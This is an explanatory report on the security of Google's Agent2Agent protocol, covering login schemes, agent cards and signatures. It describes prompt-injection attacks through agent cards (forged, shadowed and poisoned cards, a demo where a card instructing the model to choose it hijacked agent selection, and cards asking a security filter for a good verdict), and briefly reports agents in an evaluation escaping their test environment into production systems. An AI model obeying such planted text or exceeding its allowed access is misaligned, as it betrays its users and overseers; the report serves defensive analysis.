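# Security of the Agent2Agent protocol: the claims of Google and the A2A project, and what outside analysts found

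## What A2A is and what Google and the project say about its security

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets AI agents built by different companies find each other and hand over tasks. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps and can act on other systems. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, two months later. Since August 2026 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a newer body within the Linux Foundation.

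A company may buy one agent from its payroll supplier and another from its customer-service supplier, build a third itself, and find that none of them can pass work to the others. Programmers can write a connector for each pair, but every new supplier means more connectors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in finance and supply chains had this problem, and the code between the agents accounted for more of the expense than the agents themselves. With a shared protocol such as A2A, each agent needs only one interface. The protocol's security matters because an agent may send a task and its data to a program that the agent's owner did not build and cannot inspect.

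### One request, there and back

*Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), Google's launch announcement, uses hiring as an example. A manager asks an agent to find software engineers who fit a job listing, a location and a set of skills. The agent asks other, specialised agents for candidates and passes their suggestions to the manager. The manager then has it schedule interviews, and later another agent helps with background checks.

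Under the definitions in the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A*, the manager's agent is the *client agent*, which looks for help and sends the task, and the sourcing agent is the *remote agent*, which receives it. The client agent first fetches the remote agent's *agent card*, a file in JSON, a structured text format, that is usually kept at a fixed address on the remote agent's web domain. The card gives the agent's name, its address, the login methods it accepts, and its *skills*, which are the publisher's own descriptions of what the agent can do. If the skills fit the task, the client agent obtains the credential specified in the card, such as an access token, through a process outside A2A.

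The client agent then sends a message over the web, such as a request to find backend engineers in Denver, with the job listing attached. The credential goes in the header of the web request, not in the message itself. The remote agent may answer a trivial question directly, but for a candidate search it opens a *task*, a unit of work with its own identifier and state. The state changes from "submitted" to "working", and if the listing lacks a salary range, the remote agent can set it to "input-required" and wait. To get updates, the client agent can check at intervals, keep a connection open, or provide a web address where the remote agent can post them. When the state reaches "completed", the remote agent returns the list of candidates as an *artifact*, the protocol's word for a finished result. A second search can use the same *context*, an identifier that groups related tasks into one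 conversation.

The manager's agent never learns how the sourcing agent found its candidates. A2A assumes that remote agents are *opaque*, meaning that their tools, memory and plans stay hidden. Suppliers have a commercial interest in this, and the A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* also presents it as a security benefit, because two programs that share no memory or tools resemble the client and server of an ordinary web service. The drawback is that the client agent can rely only on the remote agent's card and answers.

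A2A is easy to confuse with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to another agent that decides for itself how to do the work. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that reads the stock list through MCP and orders ingredients from a supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent might decide to offer a substitute for an ingredient that has run out.

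### "Secure by default"

Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and five design principles. The protocol should let agents work together as agents and not merely as one another's tools, build on existing standards, be secure by default, support tasks that last hours or days, and carry audio and video as well as text. Surapaneni and colleagues explained the third principle, security by default, in a single sentence: "A2A is designed to support enterprise-grade authentication and authorization ..."

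Authentication means establishing who is calling, and authorization means deciding what that caller may do. OpenAPI is a widely used format for describing web services. Its authentication schemes are secret keys, passwords or tokens in the request header, and the login standards OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. The promise was that an A2A agent could require any login that an ordinary web service can.

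Support for strong logins is useful, but it is less than "secure by default" suggests. Engineers normally use that term for a product that is safe as shipped and becomes unsafe only if someone deliberately changes it. A protocol that *supports* strong logins leaves it to the person who sets up the agent to require them. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from May 2025, made the card's list of login methods optional, with a note that leaving it undefined was not recommended in production.

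In April, Google had published only a draft specification, so the claim could not be checked against a finished one. Google said it was working with partners to launch a production-ready version "later this year".

### The case for inventing nothing

The A2A project argues that a remote agent is, from the outside, a web service, because it has an address, takes requests and returns responses. Companies have long experience of protecting web services. They encrypt the connection and check the server's certificate with TLS (the technology behind the padlock in a browser), issue tokens that grant limited access, and run gateways and logs that already handle web traffic. By this argument, a new security scheme made only for agents would discard that experience and introduce mistakes of its own. The specification therefore "treats agents as standard enterprise applications, relying on established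 web security practices", and leaves the rest to systems that a company already has.

People who work on digital identity found this persuasive. Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at the login company Okta, argued in Okta's *Auth0, Google Cloud partnership raises standards for agent-to-agent authentication* (2025) that established standards contain years of work by specialists across the industry. The argument seems right for many kinds of danger. An intercepted connection or a stolen key does the same sort of harm whether or not the service uses a language model, and the existing defences work equally well in both cases.

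The premise that an agent is just another enterprise application is harder to accept in full, because agents handle input differently. A conventional application accepts requests in formats its programmers defined, while an agent reads free text, possibly from strangers, and may act on it or pass the job to another agent. A valid token establishes who sent a message, but not whether the text is safe to follow. Parecki's own version of the argument allows for this by starting with proven standards and then looking for "the gaps that emerge" when agents use them.

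### From the draft to version 1.0

Google's first revision, version 0.2, came within six weeks. *What's new with Agents* (Lin and Skinner, 2025) announced it on 20 May 2025 and said it "formalized" the login schemes, on a pattern like OpenAPI's. This put the April promise of parity in writing. The text was still inconsistent in version 0.2.1. Its passage on authentication sends the client agent to a field of the card named "authentication", but the card's definition has no such field because the information had moved to one called "securitySchemes".

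On the same day, Auth0 (2025), a login service owned by Okta, reported that it was working with Google Cloud to define A2A's authentication specifications. In its demonstration, a bank's agent asked an employer's HR agent whether a prospective customer worked there. Auth0 thought such a system had to answer questions about who is calling, whether the agent is acting for itself or for a user, how that user consented, and how to limit an agent to the permissions its task needs. Auth0 wrote that the protocol "should be able to provide good answers", which in May 2025 was still a goal for the partnership.

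On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) took over the project, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. It promised to keep A2A vendor-neutral and to continue the protocol's "focus on extensibility, security and real-world usability". The members said little about security in their own statements. Salesforce's and ServiceNow's representatives used the word "secure" in passing, while Amazon's and SAP's did not use it. Cisco's representative promised to integrate A2A with the company's own identity and messaging components. Yina Arenas of Microsoft was the most guarded. She said that open standards are "only part of the equation" and that companies also need enterprise-grade capabilities to deploy agents responsibly.

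Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025) made a similar concession for Google that day in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*. They wanted further open standards to complement A2A on subjects including trustworthy agent identity, delegated authority, agent security and reputation. These subjects overlap a good deal with Auth0's questions, and Google did not claim that the protocol covered them.

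Version 0.3 followed at the end of July. *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud* (Surapaneni and Stephens, 2025) lists as one of its new features the ability to sign "security cards", evidently meaning agent cards. A card signature is an optional cryptographic mark showing that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. According to the same post, the food companies Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service were already building A2A systems to exchange product data and sales leads, though the protocol had no stable version yet.

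Version 1.0, the stable version, was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a developer's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site. This was eleven months after the launch and later than Google had first said. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) described the release as production-ready, with signed cards, "modernized security flows" and better separation between customers who share a server. The same announcement listed security and deployment best practices among the roadmap items still to be expanded. Two of the maintainers, in the summary of their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon (2026), called the release a deliberate choice of "maturity over reinvention". Version 1.0 made the security design more exact but kept the basis Google had chosen in 2025.

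### Three voices on the same feature

By 2026, the organizations and engineers behind A2A were describing its signed cards differently. Google made the strongest claim for the cards, writing in *A year of open collaboration* (2026) that they provide "cryptographic identity verification, ensuring trust in multi-agent workflows". Todd Segal, an engineer who signed the launch post, made a broader claim in the Linux Foundation's April announcement, calling A2A "the secure foundation" on which agents work together. The two foundations' official statements include the phrase about identity verification but omit the assurance of trust.

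Individual authors on the Agentic AI Foundation's site claim less. Jones and Blount write only that a signature lets the client agent check that nobody has changed the card. Ghumare is blunter in the second part of the developer's guide: "Signing fixes card integrity. It does not fix identity." The client agent still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. This description is more accurate, because a fraudster can sign a card as correctly as a bank can. Jones is a vice president of the foundation, and Google thanked Blount among the contributors to its anniversary post, so the narrower claim does not come from people hostile to A2A.

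### Who uses it, and who decides

The published count of supporters grew fast and then levelled off. It rose from 50 partners in April 2025 to more than 100 companies by June and over 150 organisations by the end of July. The foundations still gave the figure as "more than 150" in April and August 2026, while Google cited over 100 technology companies in its anniversary post. Interest among programmers kept rising, judging by the project's stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. It had about 22,000 in April 2026 and about 25,000 in August. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors and 262 contributing organisations.

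The figures reflect real use. Microsoft and Amazon, like Google, have built A2A into their cloud platforms. The Chinese phone maker Huawei has made it the standard link between its assistant Celia and the agents inside apps, and the messaging app WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start calls and send messages through them. But an organisation can support A2A without running an agent, and none of these counts shows how many agents require a login or sign their cards.

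A2A moved again on 17 August 2026, from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation had 247 member organisations by then, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and it already housed MCP. It argues for neutral governance as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier, since more than 150 partners, some of them direct competitors, will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. Ghumare sees "exactly one practical reason" to care about the move, which is that arguments over future versions and breaking changes take place in published meetings rather than on one vendor's schedule.

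Foundation governance gives outsiders a place to press for stricter rules, and Google alone can no longer grant or refuse them. The change did not itself make any rule stricter, and neither foundation announced a new security requirement when it took the project in. The login schemes, card signatures and revised security flows came with versions 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. In August 2026 Jones and Blount still described a protocol that reuses the web's security "below the agent layer", and still expected other protocols to deal with identity, as Google's authors had in June 2025.

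## How A2A handles authentication and authorization

A2A has no login system of its own and relies on those that companies already run. It specifies fairly precisely how to send a credential, but whoever builds the remote agent makes nearly all the decisions about what a caller may do.

### One authenticated call

The client agent starts with the card. A field named "securitySchemes" describes the login methods, and a second field, "securityRequirements", sets out which of them a caller needs. Version 1.0 allows five kinds:

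- An API key is a fixed secret string that the remote agent's owner gives to a caller.
- HTTP authentication puts a username and password, or a token, in the "Authorization" header of the web request.
- With OAuth 2.0, a separate authorization server issues a token that carries limited permissions, called scopes, and usually expires.
- OpenID Connect adds to OAuth a signed statement of who has logged in.
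- With mutual TLS, both sides prove their identity with certificates when the connection opens.

The client agent obtains its credential outside the A2A protocol. For example, an administrator might copy an API key into the agent's settings, or the agent might request a token from an authorization server. The agent then attaches the credential to every request. The A2A Project's 2025 enterprise guide requires HTTP headers for this, but the version 1.0 specification's definition of an API key also allows the key in the web address, where it can easily end up in server logs.

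The credential identifies the caller, which may be a program acting for someone else. Engineers at the data company Eon found that A2A does not carry the identity of the person making the request (*What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The remote agent must reject a request whose credential is missing or invalid, typically with HTTP error code 401. If the credential is valid but the caller lacks permission, the code is 403. The A2A Project's specification suggests that builders may base permission rules on users, roles, projects or customer organisations, and may also take into account the skill, the action, the data and the token's scopes.

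These checks apply to reading or cancelling a task as well as to starting one. Ghumare advises that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task. The server should also give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise, a stranger could learn which tasks exist by guessing identifiers.

### A token for a single skill

Suppose the sourcing agent in the hiring example has two skills, searching for candidates and writing to them. Its card declares OAuth 2.0 and gives each skill its own scope, "candidates.search" and "candidates.contact". The manager wants only a search.

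1. The manager's agent reads the card and finds the authorization server's address and the two scopes.
2. It identifies itself to that server and asks only for "candidates.search".
3. The server returns a token with that scope, meant for the sourcing agent and valid for ten minutes.
4. The manager's agent sends its message with the token in the header.
5. The sourcing agent checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient, then its scope, and runs the search.

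If the sourcing agent later receives a request to write to three candidates, it should refuse. Someone who steals the token can search until the ten minutes are up, but cannot contact anyone. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* documents a working system of this type, with signed tokens and a custom scope called "calculator_a2a_execute".

The scope check in step 5 is difficult because, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an A2A request has no field that names the skill the caller wants. The remote agent has to work out the skill from free text. For example, "Find backend engineers in Denver and invite the best three" needs both scopes, but the message's structure doesn't show this. A developer can still enforce the limit by having ordinary code check the scope before the agent sends an email, instead of relying on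 the language model's judgment.

AGNTCY is an open-source project that builds an identity layer for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps. As a remedy, it proposes an A2A extension that lets the client agent declare the skill and resources it expects to use. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, because otherwise a caller could gain new ones by declaring them. Nobody has registered such an extension yet.

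### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

An agent may discover during a task that it needs more authority. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks why a checkout page is slow, and a specialist agent finds that restarting the payments service would fix it. A2A version 1.0 lets the agent move the task to the "auth-required" state and explain what it needs. If its client is another agent working for someone else, that agent can pause its own task in the same way, and the request can pass up the chain until it reaches a person who can decide.

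The specification recommends sending any credential directly to the agent that asked for it. If the credential travelled inside A2A messages, every agent along the way could read it.

The specification's working draft, as AGNTCY quotes it, leaves the scope, lifetime and revocation of the approval to the agent's builder, the credential's issuer or an extension. Under the draft, the change of state does not itself authorize anything, and agents must not assume that an approval extends to later messages on the same task.

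AGNTCY wants each credential to be tied to one task and expire when that task ends. It cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate goal, solving a benchmark, escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation shows why a permission granted to an agent in general can be too broad for a specific task, though it did not test A2A. AGNTCY's own service does not issue task-bound credentials yet either.

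### What version 1.0 requires

The specification uses three words in a fixed sense. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a builder may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The main rules on logins and permissions are these:

| Subject | Level | Rule in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | MUST | Production systems encrypt their connections |
| Authentication | MUST | The server authenticates every request, using the credentials sent and the requirements it has declared |
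| Permission checks | MUST | The server checks every operation and returns only what the caller may see |
| Server's certificate | SHOULD | The client checks it against trusted authorities |
| Webhook addresses | SHOULD | The agent refuses addresses inside private networks |
| Old credentials | SHOULD | Owners replace credentials periodically, and agents have a way to revoke them |
| Logins in the card | Optional | A card may list login methods or leave them out |
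| Logins for single skills | Optional | A skill may have requirements of its own |
| Permission model | Left to each agent | The builder decides who may do what |

Google's launch claim, "secure by default", comes closest to the truth on encryption. A client that skips the certificate check may still have an encrypted connection to an impostor, but this matters less in practice because common web software checks certificates unless a programmer turns the check off.

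The rule on webhooks, the addresses that client agents supply for task updates, is more worrying. The specification only recommends screening these addresses, though it requires a similar check on links to files. A malicious client can supply an address inside the remote agent's company network and so make the agent send requests to machines that outsiders cannot reach, an attack called server-side request forgery.

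### An agent that declares no login

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1.0 definitions, marks an agent's name, description and skills as required parts of the card, but not the two authentication fields. A card that declares no authentication is therefore valid. Yet the server must authenticate every request against its "declared authentication requirements", and it is unclear what the server must do if it has declared none.

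On a lenient reading, a server that lists no security requirements has nothing to check and can answer anyone. This reading fits the optional security fields and allows for harmless public agents, such as one that gives the weather. It also matches OpenAPI, from which A2A borrowed its login schemes. In OpenAPI, a service that lists no security requirement is open to all.

The text also supports a stricter reading, under which an agent with no login breaks the rules, and a card may omit login methods only if the owner has told callers privately how to log in. The section on errors requires servers to reject requests with missing credentials and makes no exception for open agents. The permission rules are also written for an "authenticated caller".

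The specification allows both possibilities, so a client agent cannot tell whether a card that lists no login belongs to a deliberately open agent, one with a private arrangement, or one whose builder forgot to list a login. A protocol that was secure by default would at least require the builder to write "none". The version 1.0 definition also lacks the warning that accompanied the optional field in version 0.2.1. The launch claim that A2A is "secure by default" therefore fails for logins in the ordinary engineering sense, because a builder who does nothing gets a valid card and possibly an open agent.

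### The project's reply

The A2A project extends its general argument for reusing what companies already have to identity and permissions. A bank, for example, has a staff directory, rules about who may see which account, and auditors who know both. If A2A defined its own roles and permissions, the bank would have to keep two sets of rules in agreement. The project's later guide, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, repeats this argument, and others working on the problem agree with the approach. A draft posted with the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, applies OAuth and other existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols.

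This is a good reason to leave the permission model to each agent. It does not explain why the card may omit the login methods, because requiring the card to list them would not replace anyone's directory or rules.

The reply also works better inside one company than between two. AGNTCY points out that to call a partner's agent, someone has to register the client agent with the partner's authorization server, then exchange and maintain a secret, for every partner and every agent. An IETF draft would remove the need to register in advance by letting a client agent use a web address as its identity and publish its public keys there. MCP already recommends this method where no registration exists.

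### Long-lived tokens and consent

A month after A2A's launch, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, argued that ordinary logins protect sensitive data poorly. In their example, a user gives an agent a calendar and a means of payment and asks it to book a holiday. The agent reads the whole calendar, including medical appointments, and passes a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. The booking agent could then charge the user again, by accident or on purpose, even though every login had worked correctly.

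They traced this to several omissions in A2A, which set no limit on a token's lifetime, did not require scopes narrow enough for a single payment, and had no step where the user agreed to share data. They added that even a non-malicious agent can leak information it holds through prompt injection, which is text in a language model's input data that the model follows as an instruction.

Three of their seven proposals directly concern tokens and consent. Tokens for sensitive operations would last between 30 seconds and five minutes. Scopes would be as narrow as "payment of $1000 to Hotel X on Date Y". A consent field in the message or task would state which data the agent wants to share, with whom and why. The other four proposals are a stronger check on the customer, such as a code by text message; direct transfer of sensitive data to the service provider; a single approval for related payments;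 and support for payment rules such as the European Union's PSD2.

In the revised booking, the user gives a single approval for three payments of $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi. The bank issues a five-minute token for those payments and asks the user for a code before it pays. The payments share one approval because people who see too many requests begin to approve them without reading.

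The security failures that Louck and colleagues cite come from other systems. In one, the code-hosting service GitLab kept accepting revoked tokens over connections that had stayed open. Such cases show that long-lived tokens are dangerous, but not that A2A agents commonly use them. The authorization server sets a token's lifetime, and whoever runs the server can already set it to five minutes. The criticism that A2A does not require short lifetimes still holds.

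Version 1.0 makes none of the seven proposals a requirement, but it goes part of the way on three:

- On scopes, a card can list separate ones for each skill, though a limit on a single payment is still up to the issuer.
- On consent, the "auth-required" state gives agents a standard way to stop and ask, but no rule tells them to ask before they share a calendar. Auth0's question of May 2025, how a user consents to what an agent does, therefore still has no general answer in the protocol.
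- On direct transfer, the specification recommends sending credentials straight to the agent that needs them, which does nothing for other private data.

The specification recommends replacing and revoking credentials but still sets no maximum lifetime for them. It has no special check on customers who make payments and no way to approve a series of payments together. A2A also leaves out payment rules. According to Ghumare, Google Cloud and PayPal are building payment authorization as a separate layer alongside A2A.

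Version 1.0's changes to OAuth mostly concern how a caller gets a token. The project's change list, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, includes a login method for devices without a convenient browser and support for PKCE, a check that stops a thief from exchanging an intercepted login code for a token. It also lists two outdated methods as removed, one of which has the user give a password to the client program. Google Cloud's reference still includes both, marked as deprecated, so a card can still declare them.

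### What is left for the deployer

In *How to enhance Agent2Agent (A2A) security* (2025), Florencio Cano Gabarda of the software company Red Hat described A2A as "designed with security in mind" but wrote that its built-in protection is often not enough on its own. His main concern about permissions was authorization creep, in which an agent gradually collects more access than its work needs. A2A includes guidance on what to consider when granting access, but not on how to grant it, so every deployer has to set the limits and keep them up to date.

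Cano Gabarda also recommended protection against replay, where an attacker records a valid request and sends it again. A payment agent might then pay twice. He advised that each request carry a value that works only once, preferably with a timestamp and a code that exposes tampering. Version 1.0, released after he wrote, allows agents to use a message's identifier to spot duplicates but does not require them to.

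*Safeguarding AI Agents*, an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks that credits a Google coordination team, attributes the risks to "implementation and usage practices", including badly built authentication. This is fair for an agent that accepts expired tokens, because its builder has violated a MUST requirement in the specification. It is less fair for an agent that skips the webhook check or leaves the login out of its Agent Card, because the specification allows both omissions, though the builder may also have been careless.

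## Agent cards, signatures and impersonation

Whoever publishes an agent card writes everything in it, and before the first call the client agent may have nothing else to go on. A small card for the sourcing agent in the hiring example could look like this, with its web address shortened:

```json
{
  "name": "Candidate Sourcing Agent",
  "description": "Finds candidates who match a job listing.",
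  "version": "1.0.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "sourcing.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
     "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "candidate-search",
     "name": "Candidate search",
     "description": "Searches for candidates by skill and location.",
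     "tags": ["hiring", "search"],
     "examples": ["Find backend engineers in Denver"]}
  ]
}
```

Version 1.0 requires these eight fields. Six more are optional: the provider's name, a link to documentation, an icon, the two fields about logins, and a field for signatures. The card above is therefore valid even though it has no provider name, login requirement or signature.

The owner usually puts an agent's card at /.well-known/agent-card.json on the agent's domain, where any program can fetch it. A client can also get cards from a registry (a searchable catalogue of agents) or from an administrator who enters them by hand. A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to build or choose its own. An agent may also keep a fuller card for logged-in callers, with skills that the public card leaves out.

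### How a card influences the choice of agent

Ordinary software can process the address and format fields of an agent card. The name, description and skills are free text, and A2A has no fixed vocabulary for them. Ghumare describes two ways to match a task to an agent. A developer can write a table that assigns each kind of task to an agent, or a language model can read the cards and choose.

If a model chooses the agent, the client puts the text of the agent cards into the model's prompt, along with the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the descriptions it should only compare. An unknown agent's card can therefore affect the choice before the client has sent that agent anything.

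### Four ways a card can mislead

In the month of A2A's launch, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) listed ten threats to A2A systems, several of which involve the agent card. The paper is a threat model, a reasoned list of what could go wrong, and contains no tests. Two of its four authors worked at Google and Amazon Web Services, though they describe the work as unrelated to their jobs.

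The simplest threat on their list is a forged card. An attacker registers a domain that resembles a real company's and publishes a card in that company's name. A client that trusts the card sends its tasks, and the data in them, to the attacker.

In a variant called shadowing, the attacker copies a genuine card and changes only the address. The description and skills look right because the real company wrote them. The attacker still has to get the copy to a client, perhaps through a poorly vetted registry. Palo Alto Networks, which sells products against such attacks, attributes impersonation and shadowing to "flawed identity checks in applications", meaning problems in deployment.

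A third kind of card comes from an agent that exists but exaggerates its skills to attract tasks. *Agent In the Middle*, from the security vendor LevelBlue, demonstrates this. A consultant in LevelBlue's SpiderLabs team set up four dummy agents on one machine. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currency. In the description of the fourth, the consultant wrote that it was good at everything and instructed the model always to choose it. The consultant then asked what one British pound was worth in US dollars. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency agent as the most appropriate, but it chose the fourth.

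An attacker in that position would see every task the user sends and could return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. But LevelBlue reports testing only one question on one unnamed model, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. The rogue card also contained both a boast and a direct instruction, and either might have been enough. The attacker must first control an agent on the client's list or get a new one added. The consultant did not think the problem was necessarily A2A's fault, since tools connected through MCP can impersonate one another similarly, but considered remote agents more exposed.

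The fourth danger is a card with hidden instructions that have nothing to do with choosing an agent, which Habler and colleagues call a poisoned card. The instructions can sit in any text field, including a skill's tags and example requests, and may lead the client's model to reveal data or skip a security step. The researchers recommend cleaning the text before a model reads it, for example by allowing only certain characters. Such filters work well against malicious code, which often needs special symbols, but are much weaker here because plain English instructions need only letters and spaces.

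### Signing a card, step by step

Habler and colleagues recommended signed cards about three months before version 0.3 introduced them. Version 1.0 set out how to produce and check a signature:

1. The publisher's software leaves out the signature field and writes the rest of the card in a standard form, with the field names in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. A signature covers exact characters, so both sides must start from identical text.
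2. It adds a short header with the signature method and an identifier for the key. The header may also give a web address where clients can find the public key.
3. It signs the header and the card together with a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and attaches the result to the card.
4. The client finds the matching public key, either in its own store of trusted keys or at the address in the header.
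5. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the agent's address or a word in a skill since the publisher signed, the check fails.

The standard form is easy to get wrong. Under the A2A Project's detailed rules, an optional setting such as "streaming: false" stays in the text if the publisher set it explicitly, but the specification's shorter checklist for clients calls for removing properties with default values. If the publisher follows the detailed rules and the client's programmer follows the checklist, the two texts differ and a genuine card fails the signature check. The project's Python and JavaScript toolkits include functions for producing the standard form, so most builders don't need to write their own.

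The specification makes signing agent cards optional (MAY) and recommends that clients check the signatures (SHOULD). In AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, signing and checking are independent options, and a developer has to turn on each one, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. A publisher could therefore sign every card without any client checking the signatures.

Checking signatures gives a client little protection if it still accepts unsigned cards, because a forger can delete the signature. The client has to refuse unsigned cards, at least those that claim to come from organisations it knows sign theirs.

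### Why the card's own key address is not enough

Suppose a forger copies a bank's agent card and replaces the address with their own. The bank's signature no longer matches, so the forger deletes it and creates a new key pair. They put the public key on their website, write that site's address in the new signature's header, and sign the altered card with the private key.

A client that fetches the key from that address will find that the signature is valid. The client has then followed every compulsory step in the specification, but the check shows only that whoever signed the card controls a key at an address they chose. The specification recommends fetching keys over an encrypted connection, but this doesn't help, since the forger's website can use one too.

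The client needs evidence from outside the card that the key belongs to the bank. The bank could have supplied its key when the two companies signed a contract, or the client could accept key addresses only on a domain already established as the bank's. A registry that checks its members could also confirm that the key is the bank's. The specification allows a client to keep a store of trusted keys but does not require one. In the project's Python toolkit, the developer supplies the function that finds the key, so each client's developer decides which keys to trust.

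A careless developer may get signature verification wrong, but the specification is partly at fault. It offers the key address and the trusted store as alternatives, without warning that the address alone proves nothing about the key's owner. It also forbids the use of revoked keys, but its signing rules give clients no way to check whether a key has been revoked.

### "Cryptographic identity verification"

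Google, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft (2026) have all used this phrase for signed cards, while Ghumare holds that signing does not fix identity.

The right description depends on where the client got the key. If the bank supplied it in advance, a valid signature shows that the bank signed the card, and the phrase is fair. If the client found the key only through the card, the signature doesn't establish who signed it. A2A is meant to let agents find each other across companies, including those that have never dealt with each other, and in those cases the phrase overstates what a signature proves.

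Ghumare credits the specification with distinguishing integrity from identity. The specification's introduction to signing is less careful, stating that a signature lets clients verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider". Habler and colleagues had proposed a stronger scheme, in which signatures rely on a trusted certificate authority, an organisation that checks who owns a key. A2A adopted signatures but did not require a certificate authority.

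Signing is still useful if the client already trusts the bank's key. The client can then detect cards forged in the bank's name and copied cards with a changed address. It can also detect a card that an intruder has replaced on the bank's real web server, provided the bank keeps its private key elsewhere. The ordinary certificate check would miss that replacement because the server is genuine.

A signature cannot show that a card's contents are true. An agent's owner can sign an exaggerated skill or a hidden instruction as easily as an honest description, and A2A has no step that tests whether, for example, a sourcing agent is good at finding candidates. The client also still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

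### What 310 public cards contained

For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million registered domains, taken from a March 2026 index of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The search would have missed agents on subdomains or inside company networks. It probably also missed many cards in older formats, because the validator checked for all eight fields that version 1.0 requires.

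Two people then read every card independently and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards and disagreed only about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 as malicious.

The paper reprints part of a real card for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, presumably the malicious one. Its description is ordinary marketing copy with an instruction in the middle to recommend this agent first. This is more like search-engine spam than theft, and it suggests that few people were attacking agents through public cards in 2026. However, the labels cover only the text of the cards, so an agent that stole its users' data would have counted as benign if its card looked honest.

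The paper does not report how many of the 310 cards were signed, so it does not show how widely publishers have adopted the signing feature that the project advertises.

### A filter for card text

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the specification gives no guidance on judging a card beyond whether its structure is correct. They propose SECCARD, a filter that checks a card before the client's main model reads it. SECCARD first checks that all required fields are present, then uses fixed rules to flag features such as invisible characters, suspicious addresses and unsupported superlatives. Finally, a separate language model assesses the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it act on anything else.

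The researchers tested nine models as the judge, without the fixed rules. Of the 310 real cards, they counted 28 as untrusted, combining the suspicious and malicious ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 25 of these and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards, so 64% of its 39 flags were correct.

Because benign cards outnumbered untrusted ones by ten to one, even a 5% false-alarm rate produced many false flags. The share of flags that are false grows as untrusted cards become rarer. If only 10 cards in 1,000 were untrusted, the same error rates would give about 9 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

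The real cards included too few bad examples to test the judges properly, so the researchers made more. They took 60 benign cards and altered each in ten ways, one for each type of attack they had identified. Some of the altered cards exaggerated a skill. Others listed skills that were harmless separately but dangerous together, and others contained a request to the security filter for a good verdict. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. A further test used 260 cards written by another language model, all containing attacks.

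| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught | Synthetic cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 70.8% |
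| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 25.8% |

On the synthetic cards, results ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across judge models given identical instructions, so a company that installs such a filter has to choose its model carefully. The three weakest were small models that the researchers ran on their own graphics card, the kind a company might choose to screen cards cheaply on its own machines.

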